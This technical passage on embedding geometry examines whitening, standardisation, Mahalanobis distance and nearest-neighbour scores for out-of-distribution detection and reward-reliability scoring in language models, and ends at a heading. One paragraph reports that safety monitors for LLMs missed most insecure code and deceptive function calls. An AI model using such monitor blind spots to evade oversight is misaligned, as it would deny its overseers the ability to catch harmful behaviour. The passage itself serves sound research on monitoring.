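One remedy is to whiten only the directions with the most variance and drop the rest. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) tried this with Llama-2-7B, using the whitened vectors to choose training examples. It compared seven sizes, from 128 to all 4,096 dimensions, and keeping 768 worked best. Mu and Viswanath instead drop the directions with the most variance and keep those with the least. Both methods can help if the highest-variance directions mostly encode something irrelevant, such as word frequency, and the lowest-variance ones are mostly noise. But a strange response could stand out in a direction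 that barely varies in the reference set, so the number of dimensions that works best for choosing training data may be wrong for a reliability score.

Whitening gives the data used to fit it mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation, whether the correlations it removes were spurious or useful. An engineer therefore can't use these statistics to judge whether whitening helped. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (2025) reports that language models' activations have nonzero means, unequal variances and strong covariance, and that whitening brings them close to these values. The paper takes this to mean that whitening removed spurious correlations, but the result doesn't show that they were spurious.

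### Agreement with human similarity ratings

Most evidence for these corrections comes from similarity tests. People rate how similar two words or sentences are, and researchers compute the rank correlation between those ratings and the cosines of the corresponding vectors.

Mu and Viswanath removed three components from Word2Vec vectors and two from GloVe vectors. Across seven sets of word pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and human similarity ratings rose by 1.7 points on average, although GloVe's fell from 76.96 to 74.36 on one set. The removed components largely encoded how common a word is, which is only weakly related to its meaning.

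Timkey and van Schijndel ran a similar test on transformers. They used 4,577 word pairs from four collections and represented each word by its average hidden state over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences. They compared four corrections in every layer of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet:

- Standardisation worked best. It improved agreement with the human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers.
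- Centring alone helped in most layers, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions have very large variances.
- Removing the top seven components usually helped, but the last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still agreed poorly with the ratings. In RoBERTa, removing only one component worked better. In GPT-2's last layer, no number of components helped much.
- Replacing each value by its rank within the vector helped in every layer of every model, though often less than standardisation. A rogue dimension then counts only as the highest or lowest rank, however large its value.

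After correction, the later layers agreed with the ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. Earlier studies had concluded that the last layers lose much of a word's meaning, but Timkey and van Schijndel's result suggests that these layers keep the meaning and that the rogue dimensions obscured it. This is encouraging for scores based on the last layer, but averaging over hundreds of sentences cancels much of the variation that a single response's hidden state would contain.

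Two groups proposed whitening for sentence vectors within a week of each other in 2021. Su, Cao and colleagues published *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval* first. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *WhiteningBERT*, then tested four models on seven sets of sentence pairs. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens and combined the first layer with the last. These are the correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100:

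| Model | Average, before | Average, whitened | SICK, before | SICK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 62.97 | 67.76 | 63.75 | 60.28 |
| RoBERTa | 59.53 | 67.72 | 60.75 | 59.56 |
| DistilBERT | 64.12 | 68.30 | 63.84 | 58.31 |
| LaBSE | 71.56 | 71.71 | 68.36 | 63.27 |

Whitening improves results only on average, though Huang and colleagues call the improvement consistent. On SICK, one of the seven sets, whitening made all four models worse. The choice of layers also mattered more than whitening for BERT. Adding the first layer to the last raised the average by 7 points, compared with 4.8 for whitening.

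LaBSE, which its developers had already trained to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors, gained almost nothing. Later tests found the same pattern in other models trained for comparison. Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening improved similarity scores for BERT and LLaMA but lowered them for OpenAI's embeddings and for two versions of AnglE, a method that fine-tunes a model to judge sentence similarity. They suspect that whitening helps only models without such fine-tuning.

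The largest recent test suggests that geometry predicts the benefit better than training does. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 models on seven datasets. He called a model crowded if a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, which was true of nine models. Removing the top ten principal components had opposite effects on the two groups:

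- In the nine crowded models, the average correlation between cosine and the correct answers rose from 0.324 to 0.417. It rose in every one of them.
- In the ten others, it fell by 0.014 on average, so the top components there carried useful information.

Whether a model was trained for cosine comparisons usually predicts whether it is crowded, but there were exceptions. E5-Mistral is crowded despite this training, and multilingual BERT is not crowded even though it had no such training.

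In the crowded models, comparing the ranks of the coordinates instead of their values beat cosine by 0.053. No alternative to cosine made a real difference in the other models. Most of cosine's disadvantage came from the top ten components, since removing them erased 87% of the best alternative's advantage, while removing ten random directions erased only 10%. Length-normalising every vector beforehand changed the advantage by less than 0.001, so vector length was not responsible for it.

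Parupudi's results for GPT-2 conflict with those of Timkey and van Schijndel, who could not repair its last layer by removing components. Parupudi used sentences instead of single words and averaged over each sentence's tokens, which may explain the difference. In his data, one coordinate accounted for 41% of GPT-2's variance.

The effect of a coordinate at the 1% threshold also depends on how many coordinates the model has. If all other coordinates have equal variance, a coordinate with 1% of the total variance supplies about 7% of the variation in squared Euclidean distance when there are 768 coordinates, but about 29% when there are 4,096. A share that would be harmless in BERT can therefore cause problems in a larger reward model.

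### Clusters can disappear

Clustering groups unlabelled texts by distance, so changing the distances affects it directly. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) cites Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) for the finding that making vectors more isotropic does not necessarily improve clustering. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* reports that they also got good clusters from highly anisotropic vectors.

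The two-cluster example from the section on cones shows how this can happen. Its two round clusters have centres 128 units apart in 4,096 dimensions. Two states from the same cluster are typically 90.5 units apart, and two from different clusters 156.8. The variance along the line between the centres is 4,097, so whitening shrinks distances in that direction by a factor of 64. Typical distances are then 90.50 within a cluster and 90.52 between clusters, so a distance score can barely tell the clusters apart.

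Standardisation has this effect only if the clusters differ along a single coordinate. If the difference is spread evenly over all 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate has a variance of 2, so standardisation divides them all by the same number and preserves the clusters perfectly. Mixed reference sets of code, arithmetic and conversation might therefore keep more of their structure if many coordinates separate the types.

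Whitening does not always harm real clusters. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) sorts documents into a hierarchy and searches it for matches to a query. Whitening improved this search with three embedding models on two datasets. The paper attributes the improvement to whitening removing dependencies between coordinates, which would help a method that builds groups from individual coordinates.

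### Why trained classifiers lose accuracy

The most striking evidence against whitening comes from Forooghi and colleagues, who trained a linear classifier on sentence vectors from eight models, before and after whitening, for seven tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Whitening lowered average accuracy for all eight models, for example from 79.47% to 76.28% for BERT and from 81.45% to 66.24% for LLaMA. They report that accuracy fell on every dataset, but their results include one small rise, from 82.66% to 82.80%, for AnglE-BERT on classifying question types.

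Whitening with an invertible W destroys no information. A linear classifier that scores a vector h by a · h can get the same scores from the whitened vector by using different weights and a constant. The best possible linear classifier is therefore equally good before and after whitening, so the loss in performance has to come from learning the weights with limited data.

The results by dataset support this explanation:

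| Dataset | Examples | Change for BERT (768 dimensions) | Change for LLaMA (4,096 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 10,664 | −2.2 | −11.2 |
| MPQA | 10,608 | −2.2 | −10.5 |
| SUBJ | 10,002 | −2.0 | −9.9 |
| SST-F | 8,544 | −4.3 | −11.6 |
| TREC | 5,956 | −3.0 | −29.5 |
| CR | 3,777 | −4.0 | −29.6 |
| MRPC | 1,513 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Whitening lowers LLaMA's accuracy by about 10 points on datasets with at least 8,500 examples and by almost 30 points on those with fewer than 6,000. The drop is smaller on MRPC because accuracy there had little further to fall. About two-thirds of MRPC's sentence pairs have the same answer, and LLaMA's 66.8% after whitening is what a classifier would get by always giving that answer.

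When there are fewer examples than dimensions, whitening can make all the examples equally far apart. If n points span n − 1 dimensions, whitening within those dimensions puts every pair √(2n) apart. If the whitening includes the test examples, a linear classifier then gives all of them the same score. On CR, a two-way classification task with 3,777 examples, whitening LLaMA's 4,096-dimensional hidden states lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 60.8%. A fine-tuned version of LLaMA still reached 72.3%, so in practice the collapse depends on details such as how the software handles directions with no variance.

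The same arithmetic applies to a reward model's reference set. With 3,000 reference responses and 4,096 coordinates, full whitening puts every response at the same distance from the mean, however typical or odd it is.

Whitening can also be a good first step for classification. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) looked for a direction in LLaMA-2's hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. One of its methods takes the difference θ between the average true and average false state and scores a new state x by θᵀS⁻¹x. This is the same as whitening both vectors and taking their dot product. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no linear rule does better. The method doesn't learn thousands of separate weights from the whitened data, but it still needs a good estimate of the covariance S. So Forooghi and colleagues' advice against whitening for classification is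 sound for their setup but too broad as a general rule.

*Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* offers a different explanation, based on what the tasks need. Classifiers benefit from tight clusters, which conflict with an even spread. People rate similarity in gradual steps, but tight clusters make cosine jump suddenly. To test the claim about classifiers, the researchers directly adjusted word and sentence vectors to make four classification tasks easier. IsoScore fell as the classes became better separated, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. The researchers measured only the vectors they adjusted, not new data, and say they cannot fully explain why isotropy helps with similarity.

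Both explanations probably contribute, but the first better explains the size of LLaMA's losses. A trained classifier can already compensate for a rogue dimension, so whitening mainly magnifies the noise in its input. Cosine similarity can't compensate, so a correction can improve it a lot. A reliability score can't compensate either. However, ratings of similarity in meaning don't measure whether a reward is right, and a correction that brings paraphrases closer together could also bring a correct proof closer to a flawed copy of it.

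### When the scale of a coordinate is arbitrary

One theoretical argument for standardisation is that training can leave the scale of each coordinate arbitrary, and cosine depends on that scale. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studied linear recommendation models, which give each user and each item a vector and predict interest from their dot product. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 in all user vectors and dividing it by 10 in all item vectors leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between items. One common training objective does not determine this scaling, and an extreme but equally valid solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

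Another objective, which penalises the two sets of vectors separately, as weight decay does, gives unique cosines. Steck and colleagues point out that these may still not be a good measure of similarity. Their proof covers only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

A reward model has the same freedom in its last step. If gᵢ is the final normalisation's gain for coordinate i and wᵢ is the head's weight, the reward depends on them only through their product gᵢwᵢ. Doubling the gain and halving the weight leaves every reward the same but quadruples the coordinate's contribution to squared Euclidean distance. The preference loss is the same for either split, so the gain and weight that training produces depend on the pretrained gains, the head's starting weights, the optimiser and any weight decay.

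Standardisation removes this arbitrariness completely, because doubling a coordinate also doubles its standard deviation. Whitening removes it too, along with the effect of any other invertible linear change to the hidden states. But both also remove meaningful differences in scale. If a coordinate varies little because it carries no useful information, both corrections will still enlarge it.

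## What does Mahalanobis distance correct, and what does it miss?

The Mahalanobis distance of a hidden state from the reference mean equals its Euclidean distance from that mean after whitening. It removes the cone's offset and the scale of rogue dimensions exactly. But it weights all directions equally, so thousands of uninformative directions can hide a large deviation in a single direction. It also describes the reference set with one mean and one covariance, which fits badly if the hidden states form clusters or vary widely in length.

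### Why offset and scale drop out

Suppose an engineer replaces every hidden state h with Ah + b, where A is any invertible matrix and b any fixed vector. The reference mean becomes Aμ + b and the covariance becomes ASAᵀ. The deviation from the mean is now A(h − μ), so the squared Mahalanobis distance is

(h − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (ASAᵀ)⁻¹ A (h − μ) = (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ)

The matrix A cancels, and b has already gone in the subtraction, so every hidden state keeps its old distance.

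Adding the same offset to every hidden state doesn't change Mahalanobis distances, so a reference set centred 192 units from the origin gives the same distances as one centred on it. Multiplying one coordinate by 1,000 in every hidden state doesn't change them either, so the size of a rogue dimension makes no difference. The learned gains and biases of the final normalisation also have no effect, provided no gain is zero.

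Mahalanobis distance cancels only linear maps and shifts, and only if the engineer recomputes the mean and covariance afterwards. It corrects a coordinate's scale but not the shape of its distribution, so a rogue dimension with a few extreme values still has them after any rescaling.

Pythia's final normalisation subtracts the average of a hidden state's coordinates before applying the gains, so the coordinates add up to zero at that point. As a result, one direction in the output has no variance, and the covariance matrix S has no inverse. In practice, rounding gives that direction a tiny variance, which S⁻¹ turns into an enormous weight, so the engineer has to leave the direction out.

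### A sum over principal directions

Along the principal directions u₁, u₂, …, with variances λ₁, λ₂, …, the squared distance D² is a simple sum:

D² = Σⱼ aⱼ² / λⱼ, where aⱼ = uⱼ · (h − μ)

Over the reference set, aⱼ² averages λⱼ, so every term averages exactly 1 and D² averages d, the number of dimensions. This holds for any distribution.

Equal weights work well if unfamiliar inputs deviate in many directions, but badly if they deviate in only a few. Most of the evidence comes from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, which would be 50% by chance.

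Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and tested whether Mahalanobis distance could distinguish these from the similar photographs in CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 images deviated more than the CIFAR-100 images along the 120 directions with the most variance, but about equally along the rest. The remaining directions still contributed much of the total distance, and the AUROC was only 75%.

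In other networks, the low-variance directions are the useful ones. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, repeated the test with different subsets of directions, and one vision transformer worked best with mainly the low-variance ones. For language models, *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the clearest signs of misbehaviour also appear in low-variance coordinates. The paper studies how the last token's hidden state changes from one layer to the next.

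*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried a variant score that uses only the top principal components. That score would have helped in the first case but discarded the signal in the other two. An engineer can't tell from the formula for D² which case applies to a given model, and needs examples of unfamiliar inputs to find out.

The layerwise method also replaces the full Mahalanobis distance with Euclidean distance after standardisation, which ignores correlations between coordinates. With 4,096 coordinates, it needs 4,096 standard deviations instead of a covariance matrix with 8.4 million distinct entries. But it loses most of the invariance, because only shifts and the rescaling of single coordinates still leave the distance unchanged.

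### One large deviation among thousands of directions

If the reference set is Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). The 99th percentile of this distribution is then a cut-off that only 1% of familiar inputs exceed.

Now take an input that is average except for an extra deviation of 8 standard deviations in one direction, like candidate B in the three-coordinate example. The deviation adds 64 to D², whatever the number of dimensions:

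| | 128 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Average D² | 128 | 4,096 |
| 1% cut-off | 168 | about 4,309 |
| D² with the extra deviation | 192 | 4,160 |
| Smallest single deviation that reaches the cut-off | 6.3 standard deviations | 14.6 standard deviations |

The input is well past the cut-off in 128 dimensions but looks ordinary in 4,096, because the random variation in the other 4,095 terms is larger than 64. If the rest of the input varies as a Gaussian would, the test detects such a deviation about 86% of the time in 128 dimensions and about 5% of the time in 4,096.

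Small deviations in many directions, by contrast, become easier to detect as the number of dimensions grows. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in every direction adds only 8 to D² in 128 dimensions, but 256 in 4,096, which is enough to pass the cut-off. In high dimensions, D² therefore detects a slight shift across all directions well, but detects a drastic shift in a single direction poorly.

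An engineer can also check the largest single term. Among 4,096 independent Gaussian directions, the largest deviation exceeds about 4.7 standard deviations in only 1% of familiar inputs, so a deviation of 8 would stand out. This check would miss the small shift in every direction, so it can't replace D².

Computing the distance on fewer dimensions also avoids the dilution. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) trains probes, which are small classifiers that read an answer from a layer's hidden state. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance on a vector of the probes' outputs, one per layer. This reduces the dimension from thousands to the number of layers, but the distance can then detect only what the probes measure.

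The chi-squared cut-off also assumes that the covariance is known exactly, but the inverse of an estimated covariance is unstable when samples are few. With 8,192 Gaussian reference responses in 4,096 dimensions, new responses from the same distribution have an average D² of about 8,200. A cut-off based on familiar responses that were not used to estimate S is therefore safer.

### Heavy tails and clusters

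A distribution with heavy tails has more extreme values than a Gaussian with the same variance. These values inflate the standard deviation, which can hide unusual values that are less extreme. For example, suppose a coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on 99% of inputs, and a value of 1,000 on the other 1%. Its overall mean is 10 and its standard deviation is about 100. A value of 50 is 50 standard deviations from the mean of the 99%, but only 0.4 standard deviations from the overall mean, so it adds just 0.16 to D². A massive activation that appears in only some of the reference states could have this effect.

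Robust covariance estimates reduce the problem by fitting only the most tightly grouped part of the data. Robust density estimation, a score that uses such an estimate, first reduces the number of dimensions.

Clusters cause a different error. In the earlier example of two round clusters whose centres are 128 units apart in 4,096 dimensions, the overall mean lies halfway between them, where there are no hidden states. A state at the mean has a D² of 0, the lowest possible, although it is 64 units from both centres. A state halfway between the clusters but otherwise typical has a D² of about 4,095, slightly below the average for the clusters' own members.

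The usual remedy is to give each cluster its own mean, estimate one shared covariance matrix from the variation within clusters, and use the distance to the nearest mean. The typical state halfway between the clusters then has a D² of about 8,190. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a system that screens prompts to language models, uses this method with one mean for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts. The method needs labels or a clustering step, and the shared covariance is accurate only if the clusters have similar shapes.

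### When the vectors vary in length

In a Gaussian with 4,096 equal variances, the deviations h − μ have nearly the same length, with a standard deviation of about 1% of the mean length. The lengths of real deviations can vary much more. A familiar input whose deviation is 10% longer than usual in every direction has a D² of 1.1² × 4,096 ≈ 4,956, far above the cut-off. An unfamiliar input whose deviation is 10% shorter than usual before any other shift has a D² of about 3,318, and it would need to shift by more than 31 standard deviations in one direction to reach the cut-off.

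Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found this problem in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They fitted a Gaussian to each class, with a separate mean for each and a shared covariance. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, the vectors before the classification layer varied in length much more than the fitted Gaussians predict. Longer vectors got larger distances whether or not the images were familiar. Many unfamiliar images had short vectors, so they were scored as familiar. This also explains why Mahalanobis distance often misses plain black or single-colour images, which tend to produce small activations.

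Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, is to length-normalise every vector first and then estimate the means and covariance from the normalised vectors. They set each cut-off to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the false-positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images that it also accepted. These are averages over five sets of unfamiliar images:

| Model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
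| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| ResNet50, supervised contrastive training | 95.5% | 44.5% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Average of 44 models | 42.5% | 34.9% |

Normalising helped 41 of the 44 models. The contrastively trained ResNet50 contributes an unusually large share of the average gain, which would still be about 6.6 points without it. Two of the three exceptions are transformers trained with augreg, a mix of data augmentation and regularisation. Müller and Hein found that the vectors from these two models already varied in length about as they would under a Gaussian, so there was little to correct.

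Normalising also made the classes more alike in shape, which Mahalanobis distance assumes when it uses one covariance for all of them. In SwinV2-B, a measure of how much each class's variances differ from the shared ones fell from 0.26 to 0.12. With plain Mahalanobis distance, three models failed to reject 5, 10 and 14 of 17 sets of simple synthetic images, but none failed on any set after normalising.

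Janiak and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from full length-normalisation, which lowered the average false-positive rate across 12 vision transformers from 37.2% to 36.0%. The rate fell by 5.7 points for one CLIP model but rose by about 3 points for each of two ViT models.

Janiak and colleagues suggest partial normalisation, which divides h by ‖h‖ raised to a power β. With β = 0 nothing changes, and with β = 1 all vectors get the same length. The best value varied widely between models and test sets and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates the differences in length. They choose β from the geometry of the familiar data alone, which lowered the average rate to 35.3%. The choice of model matters more than the exact value of β, because the rates for different models ranged from about 25% to 46%.

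In Llama and Qwen models, the plain Mahalanobis distance computed after the final normalisation is already Mahalanobis++, except for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is because the final normalisation includes length-normalisation, and its gains do not affect the distance.

Unequal gains make the lengths differ again, so a second length-normalisation after the gains could change the distances. Most vision transformers also have a normalisation layer near the output, and Müller and Hein's extra step still helped most of them, so it is worth testing on a language model too.

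### Subtracting the distance to a background

Ren, Fort and colleagues' remedy for the dilution is the relative Mahalanobis distance:

relative distance = D²(reference) − D²

The second term is the squared distance to a background Gaussian, which is fitted to a broader set of data. For a classifier, the reference is the nearest class and the background is all classes together. Up to a constant, the difference between the terms is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the input's density under the background Gaussian to its density under the reference Gaussian. Invertible linear maps and shifts don't change either term, so they don't change the difference.

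Suppose the reference and background have the same mean, and their variances differ only in one direction, where the background's standard deviation is 10 times as large. The other 4,095 terms cancel exactly, along with their random variation. An input that deviates by 8 reference standard deviations in that one direction gets a relative distance of 64 − 0.64 = 63.36, while familiar inputs average 0.99, so a deviation that was hard to detect in the sum over all 4,096 directions is now easy to detect.

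Ren and colleagues show the same effect in a simulation where familiar classes and unfamiliar inputs differ in only one coordinate. The AUROC rose from 83% to 100%. In their tests on real data, the gain depended on how the network had been trained:

| Task and network | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, trained from scratch | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC), pretrained BERT | 75.5% | 92.0% |
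| Requests to an assistant (CLINC), fine-tuned BERT | 97.9% | 97.6% |
| DNA sequences, pretrained BERT | 48.5% | 60.4% |
| DNA sequences, fine-tuned BERT | 55.9% | 72.0% |

After fine-tuning on CLINC, the plain distance was already excellent, and accounting for the background made no real difference. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes features that don't help distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs. But when they trained a smaller network on DNA sequences from scratch, the plain distance's AUROC peaked early at 66% and then fell to 53%, even as the network became more accurate. The relative distance improved during training and then levelled off.

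The relative distance also helped little in fine-tuned vision models. Its average false-positive rate was the same as the plain distance's in Janiak and colleagues' 12 models and 0.7 points better in Müller and Hein's 44 models. After length-normalisation, the relative distance was 4 points worse than the plain distance.

The subtraction can also remove a real signal. If the background varies as much as the reference in the direction of the deviation above, the relative distance is 64 − 64 = 0. If the background's standard deviation is half as large, the relative distance is 64 − 256 = −192, so the strange input looks more familiar than any normal one. The relative distance measures whether an input fits the reference better than it fits the background, so an input that fits neither can get almost any score.

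### Detecting unfamiliar text

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, extended the relative distance to models that write text. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a transformer for summarising documents, on BBC news articles. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over each article's tokens, and separately over its summary's tokens. They fitted the reference Gaussians to 10,000 BBC examples and the background Gaussians to C4, a large collection of web text.

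These are the AUROCs for telling other texts from BBC articles. The last column uses the perplexity of the model's summary:

| Unfamiliar texts | Article, plain | Article, relative | Summary, plain | Summary, relative | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 65.1% | 82.8% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 42.4% |
| Articles from 38 publications | 79.9% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 96.2% | 66.5% |
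| Reddit stories | 97.4% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 90.9% |
| Chat dialogues | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 85.1% |

Plain Mahalanobis distance was enough to detect dialogues and Reddit stories. The background helped most with articles from other news publishers, which resemble BBC articles in most respects. Perplexity was worse than chance on CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model tended to assign higher probability to its summaries of unfamiliar articles than to its summaries of familiar ones.

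A simple classifier trained to separate BBC articles from C4 text did even better on other news articles, with an AUROC of 99.7% for CNN and Daily Mail. But it gave those articles and dialogues similar scores, whereas the relative distance scored the articles between the BBC articles and the dialogues, closer to the BBC articles. A graded score is more useful to someone who wants to accept mildly unfamiliar text and reject extremely unfamiliar text.

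In an English–French translation model, the relative distance raised the AUROC for computing texts from 82.8% to 95.9%, but lowered it for legal texts from 51.1% to 38.9%. The legal texts therefore tended to score as more familiar than new texts from the training domain. They shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did. The model also translated them well, so the score was a good guide to whether to trust the translations, even though it failed to identify where the texts came from.

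Ren, Luo and colleagues then tested directly whether distance predicts quality. People rated summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1:

| Score | BBC articles only | All four sets of texts |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of their percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

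Among BBC articles, the relative distance was almost useless for predicting which summaries were good. It predicted quality better than perplexity on the mixed collection because the model wrote worse summaries for some of the unfamiliar sets, and the distance distinguished the sets. Combining distance and perplexity worked best, since perplexity helps to rank familiar texts and the distance identifies texts for which perplexity is unreliable. For translation, distance alone predicted quality less well than perplexity even on the mixed collection, but combining the two again beat either one.

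### Detecting wrong answers from large language models

The pattern is similar in larger models. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets of questions and summaries. They rejected the answers with the highest scores first and measured how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. On their scale, 1 matches rejecting the worst answers first and 0 matches rejecting answers at random.

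When the hidden states were averaged over each answer to compute a single distance, the plain, relative and robust versions of Mahalanobis distance all scored near or below 0 on most datasets. They were informative only on GSM8K's math problems, and there the probability of the answer was a better guide.

Averaging may be part of the reason. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that familiar and unfamiliar texts can have the same average vector even when their individual tokens differ, so no distance between averages can separate them. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead computed a distance for each token and then averaged the distances. This worked better on all but one dataset, usually with hidden states from the middle layers.

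The choice of reference set also mattered, since estimating the mean and covariance from only the tokens in correct answers raised the score by 0.2 to 0.3 on two of the datasets. Distance from correct answers measures something closer to quality than distance from all familiar answers does, but someone has to check the answers first.

Their best methods train a linear regression to predict quality from the distances at all layers. One version, which also uses the answer's probability, scored 0.816 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 0.405 for the probability alone. When they trained the regression on other datasets, its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 0.353 to 0.122, while the probability alone scored 0.277. Supervision can therefore make distances much more useful, but mainly on data like the labeled training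 data, which is a serious limitation for a score meant to detect unfamiliar inputs.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba et al., 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores, some of them based on Mahalanobis distance, on three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. It tested whether high uncertainty goes with hallucination, meaning statements that aren't supported by the given documents or by the knowledge expected of the model. The association was often weak, and the ranking of the scores changed considerably between tasks and models, so the results give little reason to rely on any one score.

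The evidence for Mahalanobis distance is stronger when it is added to another detector. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which classify a language model's behaviour as safe or unsafe, on kinds of misbehaviour absent from their training data. Adding both Mahalanobis distance and perplexity raised the share of misbehaviour detected by an average of 7 percentage points. In a 32-billion-parameter guard model, Mahalanobis distance helped most on datasets whose hidden states lay far from the line between its safe and unsafe examples. No combination detected even 20% of the cases of insecure code or deceptive function calls. Insecure code can look almost the same as ordinary code, so its hidden states may contain very little deviation for a distance to measure.

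## How do nearest-neighbour and density scores react to each correction?

Nearest-neighbour and kernel density scores use the individual reference points instead of a single mean and covariance, so they can capture clusters that Mahalanobis distance misses. However, their rankings depend on the scale of every direction, and hubs can distort them.

### Which corrections can change the ranking

The table's entries hold if an engineer fits each correction on the reference set, applies it to both reference and candidate states, and recomputes the score without changing k or the kernel width. "Same" means the correction never changes the order of the candidates.

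| Score | Centring | Standardisation | Length-normalisation | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean k-nearest-neighbour | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Cosine k-nearest-neighbour | Can change | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Single-Gaussian density, refitted | Same | Same | Can change | Same |
| Kernel density, fixed width | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |
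| Local outlier factor, Euclidean | Same | Can change | Can change | Can change |

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how sparse the space is around a candidate with how sparse it is around the candidate's neighbours. If σₓ is the distance from a reference point x to its own k-th nearest reference point, the density around a candidate h is

density(h) = 1 / (average of max(‖h − x‖, σₓ) over the k reference points x nearest to h)

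LOF is the average density around those k points divided by the density around h. A value near 1 is ordinary, and a value of 3 means the density around h is about a third of the average around its neighbours.

The refitted Gaussian keeps its ranking because an invertible linear map changes every density by the same factor. If h becomes Ah + b, the new density is

p′(Ah + b) = p(h) / |det A|

The score −log p therefore rises by log |det A| for every candidate. The candidates keep the same order, but a cut-off on −log p set before the correction no longer applies. A cut-off on the Mahalanobis distance remains valid because the correction doesn't change that distance.

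A kernel of fixed width gives no such guarantee. With a Gaussian kernel of width w, reference point hᵢ contributes exp(−‖h − hᵢ‖² / 2w²) to the density at h. After the map, it contributes exp(−‖A(h − hᵢ)‖² / 2w²), which is not a fixed multiple of the old value. Even shrinking the whole space evenly can change the ranking. Suppose candidate P is 1 unit from a single reference point, candidate Q is 2 units from three reference points that almost coincide, and all other points are far away. With w = 1, P's density is proportional to e^−0.5 = 0.61 and Q's to 3e^−2 = 0.41. Halving every coordinate changes these values to 0.88 and 1.82, so Q now looks more familiar than P. Nearest-neighbour scores and LOF keep their order here because all distances shrink by the same factor.

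The kernel score becomes invariant if the kernel takes its shape from the data, with w²S as its covariance. But this is equivalent to whitening the data and then using a round kernel, so it has the same disadvantages as whitening.

The kernel's width w determines what the score measures. With a very wide kernel, −log p(h) is approximately the average squared distance to the reference points divided by 2w², plus a constant. The average squared distance equals ‖h − μ‖² plus a constant, so the score ranks candidates by their Euclidean distance from the mean. With a narrow kernel, the nearest reference point contributes almost everything. In 4,096 dimensions, even a width equal to the data's standard deviation is narrow. At that width, with 10,000 reference points from a round Gaussian, the nearest point typically contributes hundreds of thousands of times as much as the second nearest, so the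 kernel score ranks candidates almost exactly as a nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 does.

A nearest-neighbour score can reveal outliers that Mahalanobis distance misses, but whitening can remove this advantage. In one example, two round clusters in 4,096 dimensions have centres 128 units apart and 5,000 reference states each. With k = 10, a new member of either cluster has a nearest-neighbour score of about 88. A candidate halfway between the clusters but otherwise typical has a clearly higher score, about 108, although its Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean is ordinary. Whitening shrinks the distance between the centres by a factor of 64, after which the new member and the candidate both have nearest-neighbour scores of about 88.

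### Hubs pull the score towards distance from the mean

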